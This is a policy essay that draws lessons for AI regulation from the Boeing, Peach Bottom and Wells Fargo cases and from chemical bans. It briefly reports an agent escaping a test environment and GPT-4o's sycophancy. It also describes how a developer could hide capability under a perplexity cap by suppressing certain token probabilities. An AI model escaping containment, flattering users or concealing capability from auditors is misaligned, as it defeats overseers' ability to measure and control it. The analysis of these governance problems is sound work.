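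According to the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, Boeing's procedures reserved this job for particular technicians, and none of them was working when someone closed the panel. Nobody had properly documented the work, so no quality inspector checked it. The NTSB gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide its factory workers with adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also criticized the FAA's inspections and audits as ineffective. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the deficiencies should have been evident to both Boeing and the FAA.

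The missing bolts had nothing to do with the flight-control software, so the blowout does not mean that the grounding failed to fix what it was meant to fix. A company that builds hundreds of aircraft may occasionally assemble one badly, but a single mistake should not have survived so many checks. OPB (2025) reported that Homendy told the board's meeting that "an accident like this only happens when there are multiple system failures". The evidence is mixed on whether harm returns with a different product, because the two failures differed in kind, but in both cases Boeing let a dangerous aircraft leave the factory and the regulator did not stop it.

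Homendy credited Kelly Ortberg, who became Boeing's chief executive in the summer of 2024, with many safety improvements, although she said more needed to be done. Those improvements came more than three and a half years after the MAX returned to service. The FAA had its strongest leverage to get them earlier while the plane was grounded.

### Peach Bottom

On March 31, 1987, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because of its staff's behavior. According to NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), for at least five months control-room staff, including supervisors, had at times slept or otherwise neglected their duties, particularly on the night shift. Managers either knew and condoned it or should have known. On at least two occasions, three of the four people responsible for running the plant were asleep at the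 same time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. Another time, several operators were playing video games.

The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) recounts the milder measures the agency had already tried. An inspector had seen an operator apparently asleep in June 1985. By June 1986 the agency had penalized the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, four times over violations involving staff errors, and had written to the company's chairman about complacency among the operators. The company later conceded that its own efforts since 1984 "obviously did not correct the root causes".

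The shutdown order required the company to produce a detailed plan for running the plant safely before it could ask to restart. In its first plan, in August 1987, the company blamed poor leadership at the plant, a shortage of newly trained operators, an outdated culture and slow reactions at headquarters. It promised new plant managers, more operators, retraining and a change of attitude at the site. The NRC stopped reviewing the plan in October because it did not explain why the company had been unable to find and fix its own problems, or how the proposed changes would address the causes it had identified.

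That same month, the nuclear industry's own oversight body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, visited the plant. According to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, the institute found that the company had done little to hold corporate managers accountable. The company was losing money every day the plant stayed closed, but after more than six months those losses had apparently not prompted its top executives to change.

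The company's revised plan put more of the blame on headquarters. In March 1988 its chairman and president retired, and the company moved the head of nuclear power to another project. It created a separate nuclear organization, so that the people supporting its reactors no longer also worked on its fossil-fuel and hydroelectric plants. It stationed a vice president at Peach Bottom, gave its quality staff a broader role and brought outside nuclear executives onto its safety review board.

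The NRC voted in April 1989 to let the plant restart, and one reactor restarted in May and the other in December. According to the Los Angeles Times, 24 of the plant's 39 control-room operators had worked there before the closure, and all 39 had gone through retraining. The company had kept its reactors and most of its operators but changed the management above them. Deleting an AI model does roughly the opposite, because it removes the product and leaves the managers in place.

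The closure cost the company about $250 million, mostly for replacement electricity and changes to the plant. The NRC also fined the company $1.25 million, which was the largest fine in the agency's history but only half a percent of the cost of the closure. The company had disregarded earlier penalties and could probably have absorbed this one too.

The NRC was improvising. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), a review by Congress's audit office, judged the agency's actions reasonable but found that it had no criteria for allowing a plant to restart. The auditors recommended a minimum set, which the NRC adopted in March 1990:

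- The NRC reviews and approves the company's plan.
- Inspectors check that the company has carried it out.
- Someone independent reviews the NRC's own actions.
- The public can take part.

The reform may not have lasted in every part of the plant. *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* (Lochbaum, 2018) describes how a contractor's security guards slept on duty at Peach Bottom in 2007, again with managers' knowledge. When one guard told security managers that he had filmed his sleeping colleagues, they told him to stop filming. He was suspended a week after a television station broadcast footage of sleeping guards. This time the NRC did not close the plant or fine anyone.

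By then 18 years had passed since the restart, the energy company Exelon owned the plant, and the people asleep were guards waiting to respond to an intrusion. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the changes of 1988 failed, but it does suggest that a restart condition cannot keep an organization alert indefinitely after the regulator has signed off.

### Wells Fargo

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, imposed a milder restriction on Wells Fargo, one of the country's largest banks. According to American Banker's *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order*, employees had opened large numbers of credit-card and checking accounts without customers' permission to meet quotas set by managers. There was nothing wrong with the accounts as products. If regulators had forbidden the bank to offer credit cards, managers could have set quotas for something else.

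The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) announced that the bank could not grow beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and controls. It could still take deposits and make loans. The Fed said Wells Fargo had put growth ahead of managing its risks, and that its weak systems had kept serious problems from being properly reported to the board of directors. Every director had to sign the order. Wells Fargo also agreed to replace four of them, but *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, points out that the order did not require this.

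The cap held Wells Fargo to $1.95 trillion in assets. The bank expected the cap to reduce its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million, less than 2 percent of its profit the year before, according to *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*.

A growth cap costs a company little at first but more every year, because the company falls further behind the size it could have reached. The company in the worked example nets $85 million a year without the precaution and $57 million with it. Suppose a regulator caps the company's size until it adopts the precaution, and that its income and costs would otherwise both grow by 10 percent a year. If it never adopts the precaution, it keeps netting $85 million a year. If it adopts the precaution at once, it earns less at first, passes $85 million in the fifth year, and has earned more in total after about seven years.

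But if the company could double in size every year, reform would pay almost immediately, because the careful version would earn $114 million in the first year. A cap is therefore a much stronger threat to a fast-growing AI developer than to a mature bank. A regulator could cap users, revenue or computing power, though a cap on users would do little about harm from a few very dangerous uses.

The Fed lifted the cap on Wells Fargo's growth in June 2025, more than seven years after imposing it. It had reviewed the bank's reforms and an outside assessment of them, and had conducted its own assessment (Federal Reserve, 2025). Michael Barr, a Fed governor, credited management, the board and strict supervision, and said all three would have to continue (Reg Report, *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo*, 2025). The Fed ended the rest of the order in March 2026, after a second outside review.

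The cap may also have changed what the bank rewarded. American Banker reported that the bank's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, made $40 million in 2025, partly because the board credited him with freeing the bank from the order. Managers who once set quotas for new accounts now worked for a chief executive with a large personal incentive to satisfy the regulator.

It is harder to know how much the bank changed. American Banker reports that regulators lifted seven other enforcement actions against Wells Fargo in less than five months of 2025, after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, so more lenient regulation may be part of the explanation. Barr, who had led the Fed's supervision of banks until that February, still called the reform successful, which counts against that explanation. The bank had also paid about $5 billion in penalties and compensation over the accounts, so it isn't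 possible to separate the effect of the cap from the effect of those payments.

Problems remained elsewhere in the bank. In September 2024, while the cap was still in force, another regulator found deficiencies in Wells Fargo's controls against money laundering. The bank's resulting agreement with that regulator was still in place when the Fed ended its order.

### Did the condition concern the product or the organization?

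| | Boeing 737 MAX | Peach Bottom | Wells Fargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Passenger flights, for 20 months | Both reactors, for about 26 and 32 months | Growth, for seven years and four months |
| Main condition for ending the stop | Revised software and pilot training | A management plan that the NRC approved and inspected | Better governance and risk controls, with outside review |
| What stayed much the same | Boeing's oversight of its factories | The reactors and most of the operators | The bank's ordinary products |
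| Later trouble | Door plug blowout, 2024 | Sleeping guards, 2007 | Weak money-laundering controls, 2024 |

Regulators required organizational changes before lifting the restrictions on Peach Bottom and Wells Fargo, and Philadelphia Electric and Wells Fargo both changed their leaders and controls enough to satisfy them. Boeing's conditions concerned the product. It repaired its aircraft and then had a serious failure that investigators traced to poor training and oversight. These outcomes are consistent with companies changing little beyond what is required to end a stop.

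Three cases are too few to show whether companies change after a recall or a forced closure, and they lack a common measure of success. An accident exposed Boeing's weaknesses, whereas the main evidence that the other two companies improved is that their regulators said so. A determined company can produce organization charts and training records without changing how its managers behave under pressure. Philadelphia Electric's first plan may have been an attempt to do this, and the NRC deserves credit for sending it back.

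The regulators also chose their conditions to fit the problem. Peach Bottom and Wells Fargo had no faulty product to repair, so the regulators had to look at management. Boeing's aircraft had a specific and deadly technical fault, and fixing it provided a natural point at which to end the grounding.

AI incidents will usually look more like Boeing's, because there is nearly always something technical to fix, such as a prompt, a filter or a reward signal. Anthropic trained a new classifier to get Fable 5 back, and xAI added filters to Grok. A regulator can check such a fix in days, and as soon as it works, the company and its customers will press to end the shutdown. Anyone who also wants changes in management would have to make them a condition of restarting before then.

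Organizational conditions take much longer to check. Peach Bottom's owner needed a year to produce a plan that the NRC would review in full, and another year to carry it out. Keeping an AI model completely shut down for that long would be very hard if many businesses relied on it. A growth cap avoids this problem because existing customers keep the product, which is probably why the Fed could leave one in place for seven years.

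But a cap lets the existing harm continue. In the worked example, society loses $50 million a year from the careless product, so holding the company at its present size for seven years would cost $350 million. A cap would be a poor response to a product that was still killing people, but it makes sense once the company has ended the worst practice and the regulator is waiting to see whether the organization has changed.

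### Would it work on an AI company?

A skeptic could say that Peach Bottom and Wells Fargo are poor models for AI because their industries are so different. A nuclear plant needs a license throughout its life, the NRC keeps inspectors on site, and few competitors could take a local electricity company's customers during a closure. These conditions of the industry may have produced the reforms, and the wording of the regulators' conditions may have mattered little.

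Continuing regulatory approval, government inspectors and a lack of competitors do not explain the contrast with Boeing very well, because Boeing has all three in large airliners. Wells Fargo has plenty of competitors, and its asset cap still seems to have worked. Inspectors were also not enough by themselves at Peach Bottom. The NRC learned how common sleeping on duty was there only after a tip, although one of its inspectors had apparently seen it happen two years earlier.

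These features do affect whether a regulator can demand organizational change at all, and the license is probably the most important. The NRC closed Peach Bottom because it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely, and the company then had to restore that assurance. The NRC did not have to wait for an accident or prove in court that the operators had hurt anyone. It could also add new limits to the license. In March 1989, as Lochbaum recounts, it restricted operators to 60 hours of work a week.

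Only some AI companies need a regulator's permission to operate. Robotaxi companies in California need permits, and of the AI cases, the suspension of Cruise's permits changed a company's management most. Developers of general-purpose models don't need a license to release them in the United States or the European Union. California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. The European Commission would have to show that restricting a model was necessary, whereas the NRC could withhold permission. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could keep operating until a covered incident occurred, even if its staff were ignoring every alarm.

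None of these laws places inspectors inside AI companies. The government researchers who tested Fable 5's new safeguards were there to examine the model, not to watch how Anthropic's managers made decisions. An inspector who sat in on release meetings would be more likely to notice managers overriding warnings, as OpenAI's managers reportedly did before the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. But the inspector might also grow used to the company's habits and stop objecting, and Boeing's history shows that inspections can be ineffective for years.

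Philadelphia Electric had to buy power elsewhere while its reactors were idle, but it kept its customers. An AI company's customers can switch to another developer within hours and may not come back, which makes closure a stronger deterrent. But closure also protects the public less, because those customers may move to an equally harmful product.

Congress could add the NRC's general restart criteria to the Kill Switch Act almost unchanged, without creating a license. The NRC wrote those criteria only after the Peach Bottom shutdown, when it had to work out what the plant must do to restart while it was already idle. The Secretary of Homeland Security would be in a similar position under the bill, but with a system that might have to restart in days. With the criteria in place, the Secretary could let a company restart provisionally after a technical repair, and limit its growth until inspectors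 confirmed that it was carrying out an approved plan to change how it made decisions.

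## What do bans on whole technologies show?

When regulators grounded the 737 MAX or closed Peach Bottom, other aircraft makers and power companies carried on as before. A ban on a whole class of products stops rivals too, which matters most in a market where a careful company loses customers to a careless one.

Suppose two companies each sell the careless product from the worked example, and each earns $100 million a year from half the market. The $40 million precaution makes a product slower and more likely to refuse requests, so if only one company adopts it, half of that company's customers move to the rival. Harm grows in proportion to sales, and each company still bears 10 percent of the harm it causes. The table gives each company's net gain in millions of dollars a year.

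| | B careless | B careful |
|---|---|---|
| A careless | A 85, B 85 | A 127.5, B 8.5 |
| A careful | A 8.5, B 127.5 | A 57, B 57 |

A company that takes the precaution alone ends up with $8.5 million a year instead of $85 million. Because so many customers switch to the careless product, total harm falls only from $300 million to $240 million. If both companies take the precaution, harm falls to $60 million and each gives up only $28 million. Closing one careless company leaves harm at $300 million if all its customers move to the other.

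Both companies would still prefer no ban, because each nets $85 million without one and $57 million with one. But a ban on the careless version may let them charge more for the careful one. If customers pay each company an extra $30 million, each nets $87 million, and both have a reason to support the ban.

Lawmakers must also define what they are banning. Under a narrow definition, producers can switch to a closely related substitute that causes similar harm, which is called regrettable substitution, while a broad definition also deprives people of useful products. Producers can also carry on abroad unless other countries adopt the ban.

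### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and aerosol cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but other uses kept growing. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when tighter rules began to look unlikely. The substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would have bought them while CFCs remained legal.

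DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs in 1986. The next year governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that at first required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman still told US senators that the evidence did not justify stopping production. Later that month a scientific panel led by NASA reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would stop. Governments then brought the deadlines forward, requiring industrial countries to end almost all CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

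James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, who studied DuPont's strategy, argue that the company saw a chance to profit. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, and a ban would create a market for expensive substitutes that few competitors could make. The timing of the announcement suggests that the evidence of damage mattered as well. But the profits depended on governments acting first, because customers had no reason to pay more for substitutes while they could still buy CFCs.

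Some of the substitutes, called hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not destroy ozone, but they caused a new problem by trapping heat. Over a century, HFC-134a, which replaced CFC-12 in car air conditioners, warms the climate about 1,400 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The figure for CFC-12 is more than 10,000, so the switch was an improvement even for the climate. But HFC use grew quickly as more people bought air conditioners, and the treaty did not restrict it.

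Governments met in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016 and amended the Montreal Protocol to cut HFCs by more than 80 percent over about three decades. The United Nations estimates that this could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Chemours, which DuPont had spun off the year before, and its rival Honeywell supported the amendment, and both were selling replacements for HFCs. One of those replacements breaks down into an acid that persists in water, so governments may have to revise the rules again.

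The original ban still achieved its purpose. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projects that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

### PFOA and GenX

PFOA is a chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon. It does not break down in nature, it stays in human blood for years, and researchers have linked it to kidney and testicular cancer. DuPont's supplier, 3M, announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOA. DuPont responded by making its own at a plant near Fayetteville, North Carolina.

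In 2006 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) persuaded eight manufacturers, including DuPont, to join a voluntary phase-out of PFOA and closely related chemicals. The companies agreed to cut the chemicals in their emissions and products by 95 percent by 2010 and to work toward eliminating them by 2015. The EPA reported that all eight met the goals.

DuPont replaced PFOA with GenX, a smaller molecule from the same chemical family. GenX leaves the body faster, but it also resists breaking down and travels easily in water. The EPA allowed DuPont to make it in 2009, on condition that the company capture 99 percent of what the production process would otherwise release. Chemours took over the plant in 2015.

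Mei Sun, Detlef Knappe and colleagues reported in 2016 that samples taken from the Cape Fear River in 2013 averaged 631 parts per trillion of GenX. The samples came from downstream of the plant, where a utility draws drinking water for the Wilmington area. The average was 63 times the drinking water limit of 10 parts per trillion that the EPA set in 2024. A year later, the EPA said it planned to rescind that limit. The utility's treatment removed almost none of the GenX. Most residents heard about the contamination only in June 2017, from a local newspaper.

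Chemours told officials that the GenX in the river came mainly from another process at the plant, which had released it as a by-product since about 1980. If so, much of the pollution began long before GenX replaced PFOA, and the case is a less clear example of substitution than people usually suggest. Even so, the EPA's 2009 order was inadequate because it did not cover by-products. The plant could capture 99 percent of the GenX it made on purpose and still pollute the river. In 2019, after regulators had spent more than a decade on two chemicals from this one plant, Chemours agreed to pay North Carolina a $12 million penalty and to cut its GenX emissions to the air by 99 percent.

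### Leaded petrol

Bans on leaded petrol (gasoline) worked well where they applied, but took decades to cover the world. Oil companies began adding a lead compound to petrol in the 1920s to make engines run smoothly. Lead damages children's brains. It also ruins the catalytic converters that clean a car's exhaust, which gave carmakers their own reason to want it gone. The United States finished its phase-out for road vehicles in 1996, and the European Union banned sales from 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. The UN Environment Programme, which had campaigned against leaded petrol since 2002, estimated that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

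Part of the delay was innocent, because refineries in poorer countries needed expensive changes to make unleaded fuel. But Innospec, an American company whose British factory was the last major producer of the additive, bribed officials to keep buying it. In March 2010 Innospec pleaded guilty in the United States to charges that included bribing Iraqi officials. It had also paid to make a competing additive fail a test in Iraq. Its British subsidiary pleaded guilty to conspiring to bribe officials in Indonesia, where the payments helped delay the switch to unleaded fuel.

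The US Securities and Exchange Commission counted more than $6 million in illicit payments across the two countries, for contracts that brought Innospec about $60 million in profit. The company agreed to pay American and British authorities $40.2 million in total. This was less than the profit because the authorities had based the penalty on what the company could afford. British courts later jailed two of Innospec's former chief executives.

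Innospec is a clear example of an organizational hazard that persisted after a ban. Governments had removed the product from its largest markets, but the company still had a factory, a shrinking list of customers and good reason to keep those customers.

### What made the difference

A ban can work even if it names products instead of the harm they do. The CFC treaty lists chemicals by name, and it worked partly because governments could revise it. Scientists review the evidence at least every four years, and governments can bring forward the deadline for a listed chemical without negotiating a new treaty. A definition based on harm can also miss things. HFCs fell outside a treaty about ozone because they did a different kind of harm. The PFOA program covered a group of related chemicals, but GenX was just different enough to fall outside it.

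Profit helped in the CFC case because the companies that stood to lose from the ban could also sell the replacements. DuPont also profited from replacing PFOA, but a profitable alternative is useful only if someone has checked that it is safer. Innospec had a more basic problem because other companies would earn most of the money from unleaded fuel.

CFCs were the easiest to monitor because they spread through the whole atmosphere, so researchers could detect emissions without relying on factories' own records. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, by roughly 13,000 tonnes a year. Other researchers traced around half of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. GenX was harder to monitor because researchers first had to work out which chemical to look for.

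Trade rules gave countries a reason to join the CFC treaty. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members, so a producer that moved to a non-member country would have lost most of its customers. The treaty also set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the switch away from CFCs, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. No comparable treaty covered leaded petrol, and Innospec could legally sell the additive wherever a government still allowed it.

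### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that lawmakers in the United States and Britain have proposed banning AI systems far more capable than people. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced their bill on September 3, 2026, and released it on September 23.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Only the second refers to harm, so the first would cover a sufficiently capable system even if all it did was cure diseases.

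The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The approval requirement would give the government the kind of leverage the nuclear regulator had over Peach Bottom.

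Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty". Unlike model deletion, prison threatens the managers who make the decisions. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. They might therefore apply to an executive who ignored a warning, but probably not to one who had sincerely come to believe that the system was safe, as NASA's managers did before the Challenger launch.

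The main objection to the bill is that it would outlaw systems people already use. Besides superintelligence itself, it bans "precursor" characteristics, defined as any that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, including inside a company. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason points out that the bill's sponsors said in September that today's models can automate such research and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another listed trait. By the sponsors' description, the bill would ban the leading models now on the market.

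This objection seems right about the precursor clause. A model helps with AI research largely by writing and testing code, the same skill that makes it useful to a hospital or a bank. The sponsors might answer that the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer could repair its model instead of losing it. But removing one capability tends to damage others. The filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 to block a hacking technique also increased the number of harmless coding requests that were blocked.

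One reason to write the clause broadly is that developers could evade a list of forbidden models by releasing the same thing under another name. The CFC treaty was broad but allowed exemptions for essential uses with no good alternative, and manufacturers kept putting CFCs in asthma inhalers for years after the general ban. A similar exemption could keep a medical or security tool available while the department examined it, although companies would press to have every profitable product declared essential.

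Casar has since suggested a shorter bill that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then does the same. The current bill uses the term once and does not define it. The term would be hard to define because AI already does part of this work. Reason cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. To write a ban, lawmakers would have to decide how much of the research AI may do.

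A ban in one country also leaves developers free to work elsewhere. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says the bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements, and the sponsors' summary adds export controls. Like the CFC trade rules, export controls could put countries that stay out at a disadvantage. They would work better on the specialized chips that advanced AI needs than on model weights, because inspectors can count chips, while anyone with a copy of the weights can send the file abroad.

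Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Even if it passed, it would do little about many ordinary organizational hazards. The superintelligence ban would not cover a carelessly built chatbot or a biased hiring tool, and the precursor clause would apply only if the product had a listed trait. The bill is better suited to a race in which each developer builds more powerful systems because it expects the others to. Banning the sale of the most powerful systems would reduce the reward for building them first.

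### Altman and Brockman's shared limits

OpenAI proposed a more flexible restraint on that race. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The safeguard requirement would serve as a restart condition for the whole industry.

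Altman and Brockman want all developers to follow the same rules so that cautious ones do not fall behind. They say OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost" after an agent escaped a test environment.

Companies may ask for limits on themselves when they bear enough of the harm. Both companies in the table do better without a ban because they bear only 10 percent of it, but a developer that lost control of a very powerful system might suffer along with everyone else. If each company bears 40 percent, it nets $40 million a year when both are careless and $48 million when both are careful, so both would welcome a rule requiring care. Neither can safely become careful before the other, because a company that is careful alone nets only $4 million.

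The same arithmetic shows why a promise would not be enough. When one company keeps to the agreement, the other can net $60 million by breaking it, $12 million more than by complying. To deter that, the expected penalty must exceed $12 million. If inspectors catch only one violation in four, the fine must exceed $48 million. OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to those that did not.

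Self-interest may also explain the proposal, since shared limits might suit a company that is already near the front, much as the CFC ban suited DuPont. That would not make the limits a bad idea, but it is a reason to have someone other than the leading developers set them.

### Can anyone measure the limit?

OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and a lower value is better. In pretraining, developers train a model on huge amounts of text to predict the next token. They then test it on text it has not seen and record the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

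The measure has kept track of progress while many other tests have become too easy, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own figures, although he acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where it stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for publishing them anyway.

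Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures in return and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he objected that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on perplexity would restrict one source of capability but leave developers free to do more reinforcement learning.

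Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Lorica reports Kaplan's concern that a cap on perplexity would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. GPT-4o's flattery, for example, came partly from this stage of training. A cap could therefore lead to an AI version of GenX, in which developers meet the limit by relying more on a method that causes different problems.

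In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates the size of the loophole by comparing 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52 percent of the progress would have continued under a cap (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). A year's progress would then take about 23 months.

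Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' private models. The result also covers a period without a cap. Under a real cap, developers who could no longer improve pretraining would presumably put more money and staff into everything else, so the cap might slow them less than the result suggests.

A developer could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to a letter that does occur.

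An auditor would notice that, but a milder version might be harder to catch. Suppose certain tokens make up 1 percent of ordinary text, and a model normally gives them a probability of one half when they come up. If the developer trains it to give them one in a billion instead, the loss rises by 0.01 × ln(500,000,000), or about 0.2. Perplexity then rises by 22 percent, for instance from 8 to about 9.8, although the model might be almost as useful as before. Auditors would need access to the training methods and data to find such tricks. Larsen and colleagues suggest they also retrain models to bring out hidden abilities.

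Research would also continue during the pause. Developers could keep discovering better training methods without using them, then advance very quickly once the limit rose or a developer broke it. Thieves could also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining methods as well. Such research would be much harder to monitor than a score, since a new method may exist only in a few people's heads.

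They still support a perplexity limit, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think it would give people more time, and governments or companies could later add limits on other kinds of training. The CFC treaty developed similarly, from a partial cut in a few chemicals to a near-total ban. But the AI proposal lacks two things that treaty had: a body that could change the rules, and trade restrictions on countries that stayed out.

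Existing laws may need the same kind of revision. Caputo (2025) observed in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing rules that assumed more advanced AI would come from larger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to other methods. A rule that counts only the pretraining run could miss a dangerous model whose abilities come from later training.

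## How would enterprise liability change a company's choices?

Lawmakers who limit how companies train AI have to revise the limit whenever companies find another way to train it. Enterprise liability avoids that problem by making a company pay for the harm caused by any model it releases, which gives the company a reason to make the next one safer.

### Where the idea comes from

Law professor Guido Calabresi set out the economic case in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Because preventing accidents costs money, he thought the law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and prevention rather than the number of accidents. Officials could try to work out which precautions are worth their cost. Or they could make the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can reduce the harm at the lowest cost, pay for the harm and leave that party to find the precautions. The second approach suits AI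 because a developer usually knows more than a regulator about how to make its product safer. In the worked example, the company can prevent $120 million of harm for $40 million, while a bystander probably could not prevent it at any price.

*The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability* (Keating, 1997) recounts a 1985 history of enterprise liability by George Priest, one of its critics. Priest argued that modern product liability law appeared almost fully formed in the mid-1960s, after scholars had spent thirty years building the case for it. Those scholars believed that manufacturers had far more power than consumers to prevent injuries and could spread the cost through their prices. They also believed that manufacturers who paid for every accident would take the right precautions, sell the right amount and look for safer designs.

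Priest thought this made manufacturers bad insurers. A health insurer can discourage waste by charging a copayment, but a manufacturer cannot easily charge a reckless buyer more than a careful one. This objection is weaker for a company that runs its own model, because the company can see much of how each customer uses it. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, imagines AI companies offering a florist more generous terms than a hospital for this reason.

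Keating thinks the economists on both sides have missed the judges' own reasoning, which is mostly about fairness. In a 1968 case, a drunken Coast Guard sailor returned to his ship in a dry dock and opened some valves, flooding the dock. Judge Henry Friendly made the government pay, reasoning that a business should answer for accidents "characteristic of its activities" and that drunkenness among sailors is characteristic of running ships. Keating argues that when a business can spread the costs of such accidents among the people who benefit from it, doing so is fairer than leaving the costs with whoever was hurt. The argument is especially strong for people outside an AI company, who bear some of the risk and get none of the profit. But it is an argument about who should pay, and a fair rule might not prevent any accidents.

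### How much care, and how much product

The table shows the hypothetical company's net gain under negligence, where it pays only if it was careless, and under strict liability, where it pays either way. The figures are based on the assumptions that courts make no mistakes and that victims recover everything the rule allows.

| $ millions a year | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
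| Company pays 10 percent of the harm | 85 | 57 |
| Full liability for negligence | −50 | 60 |
| Full strict liability | −50 | 30 |
| Society's net gain | −50 | 30 |

Either kind of full liability is enough to make the company careful. Strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity people undertake, as the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980. Ramakrishnan illustrates this in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* with a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles endanger pedestrians, but few judges would let a jury call a careful driver negligent for choosing them. A driver who had to pay for any accident would take the longer route only if the view were worth the added risk.

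Suppose the company's product earned only $60 million a year. With the precaution costing $40 million and the remaining harm $30 million, society would lose $10 million a year. Under a negligence rule, the company would keep selling the product, because it would make $20 million a year while the victims bore the remaining harm. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for that harm too, so it would lose $10 million a year and stop selling. No regulator would have to order the shutdown, or even know that the product was doing more harm than good.

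Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks this difference is crucial for the most advanced AI, because even the best available precautions may not make it safe. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he argues that a court in a negligence case would consider whether the developer had done the standard testing, but probably not whether it was reasonable to release the model at all.

Ramakrishnan disagrees. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too dangerous for anyone to take, and Ramakrishnan sees no reason a court could not rule the same way on a model. A developer that admitted releasing a model it could not make safe would risk extra damages. This argument seems right for flagrant cases, but it helps less with a product like the $60 million one, where a jury would need quite accurate figures for both earnings and harm to see that the product was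 a net loss to society.

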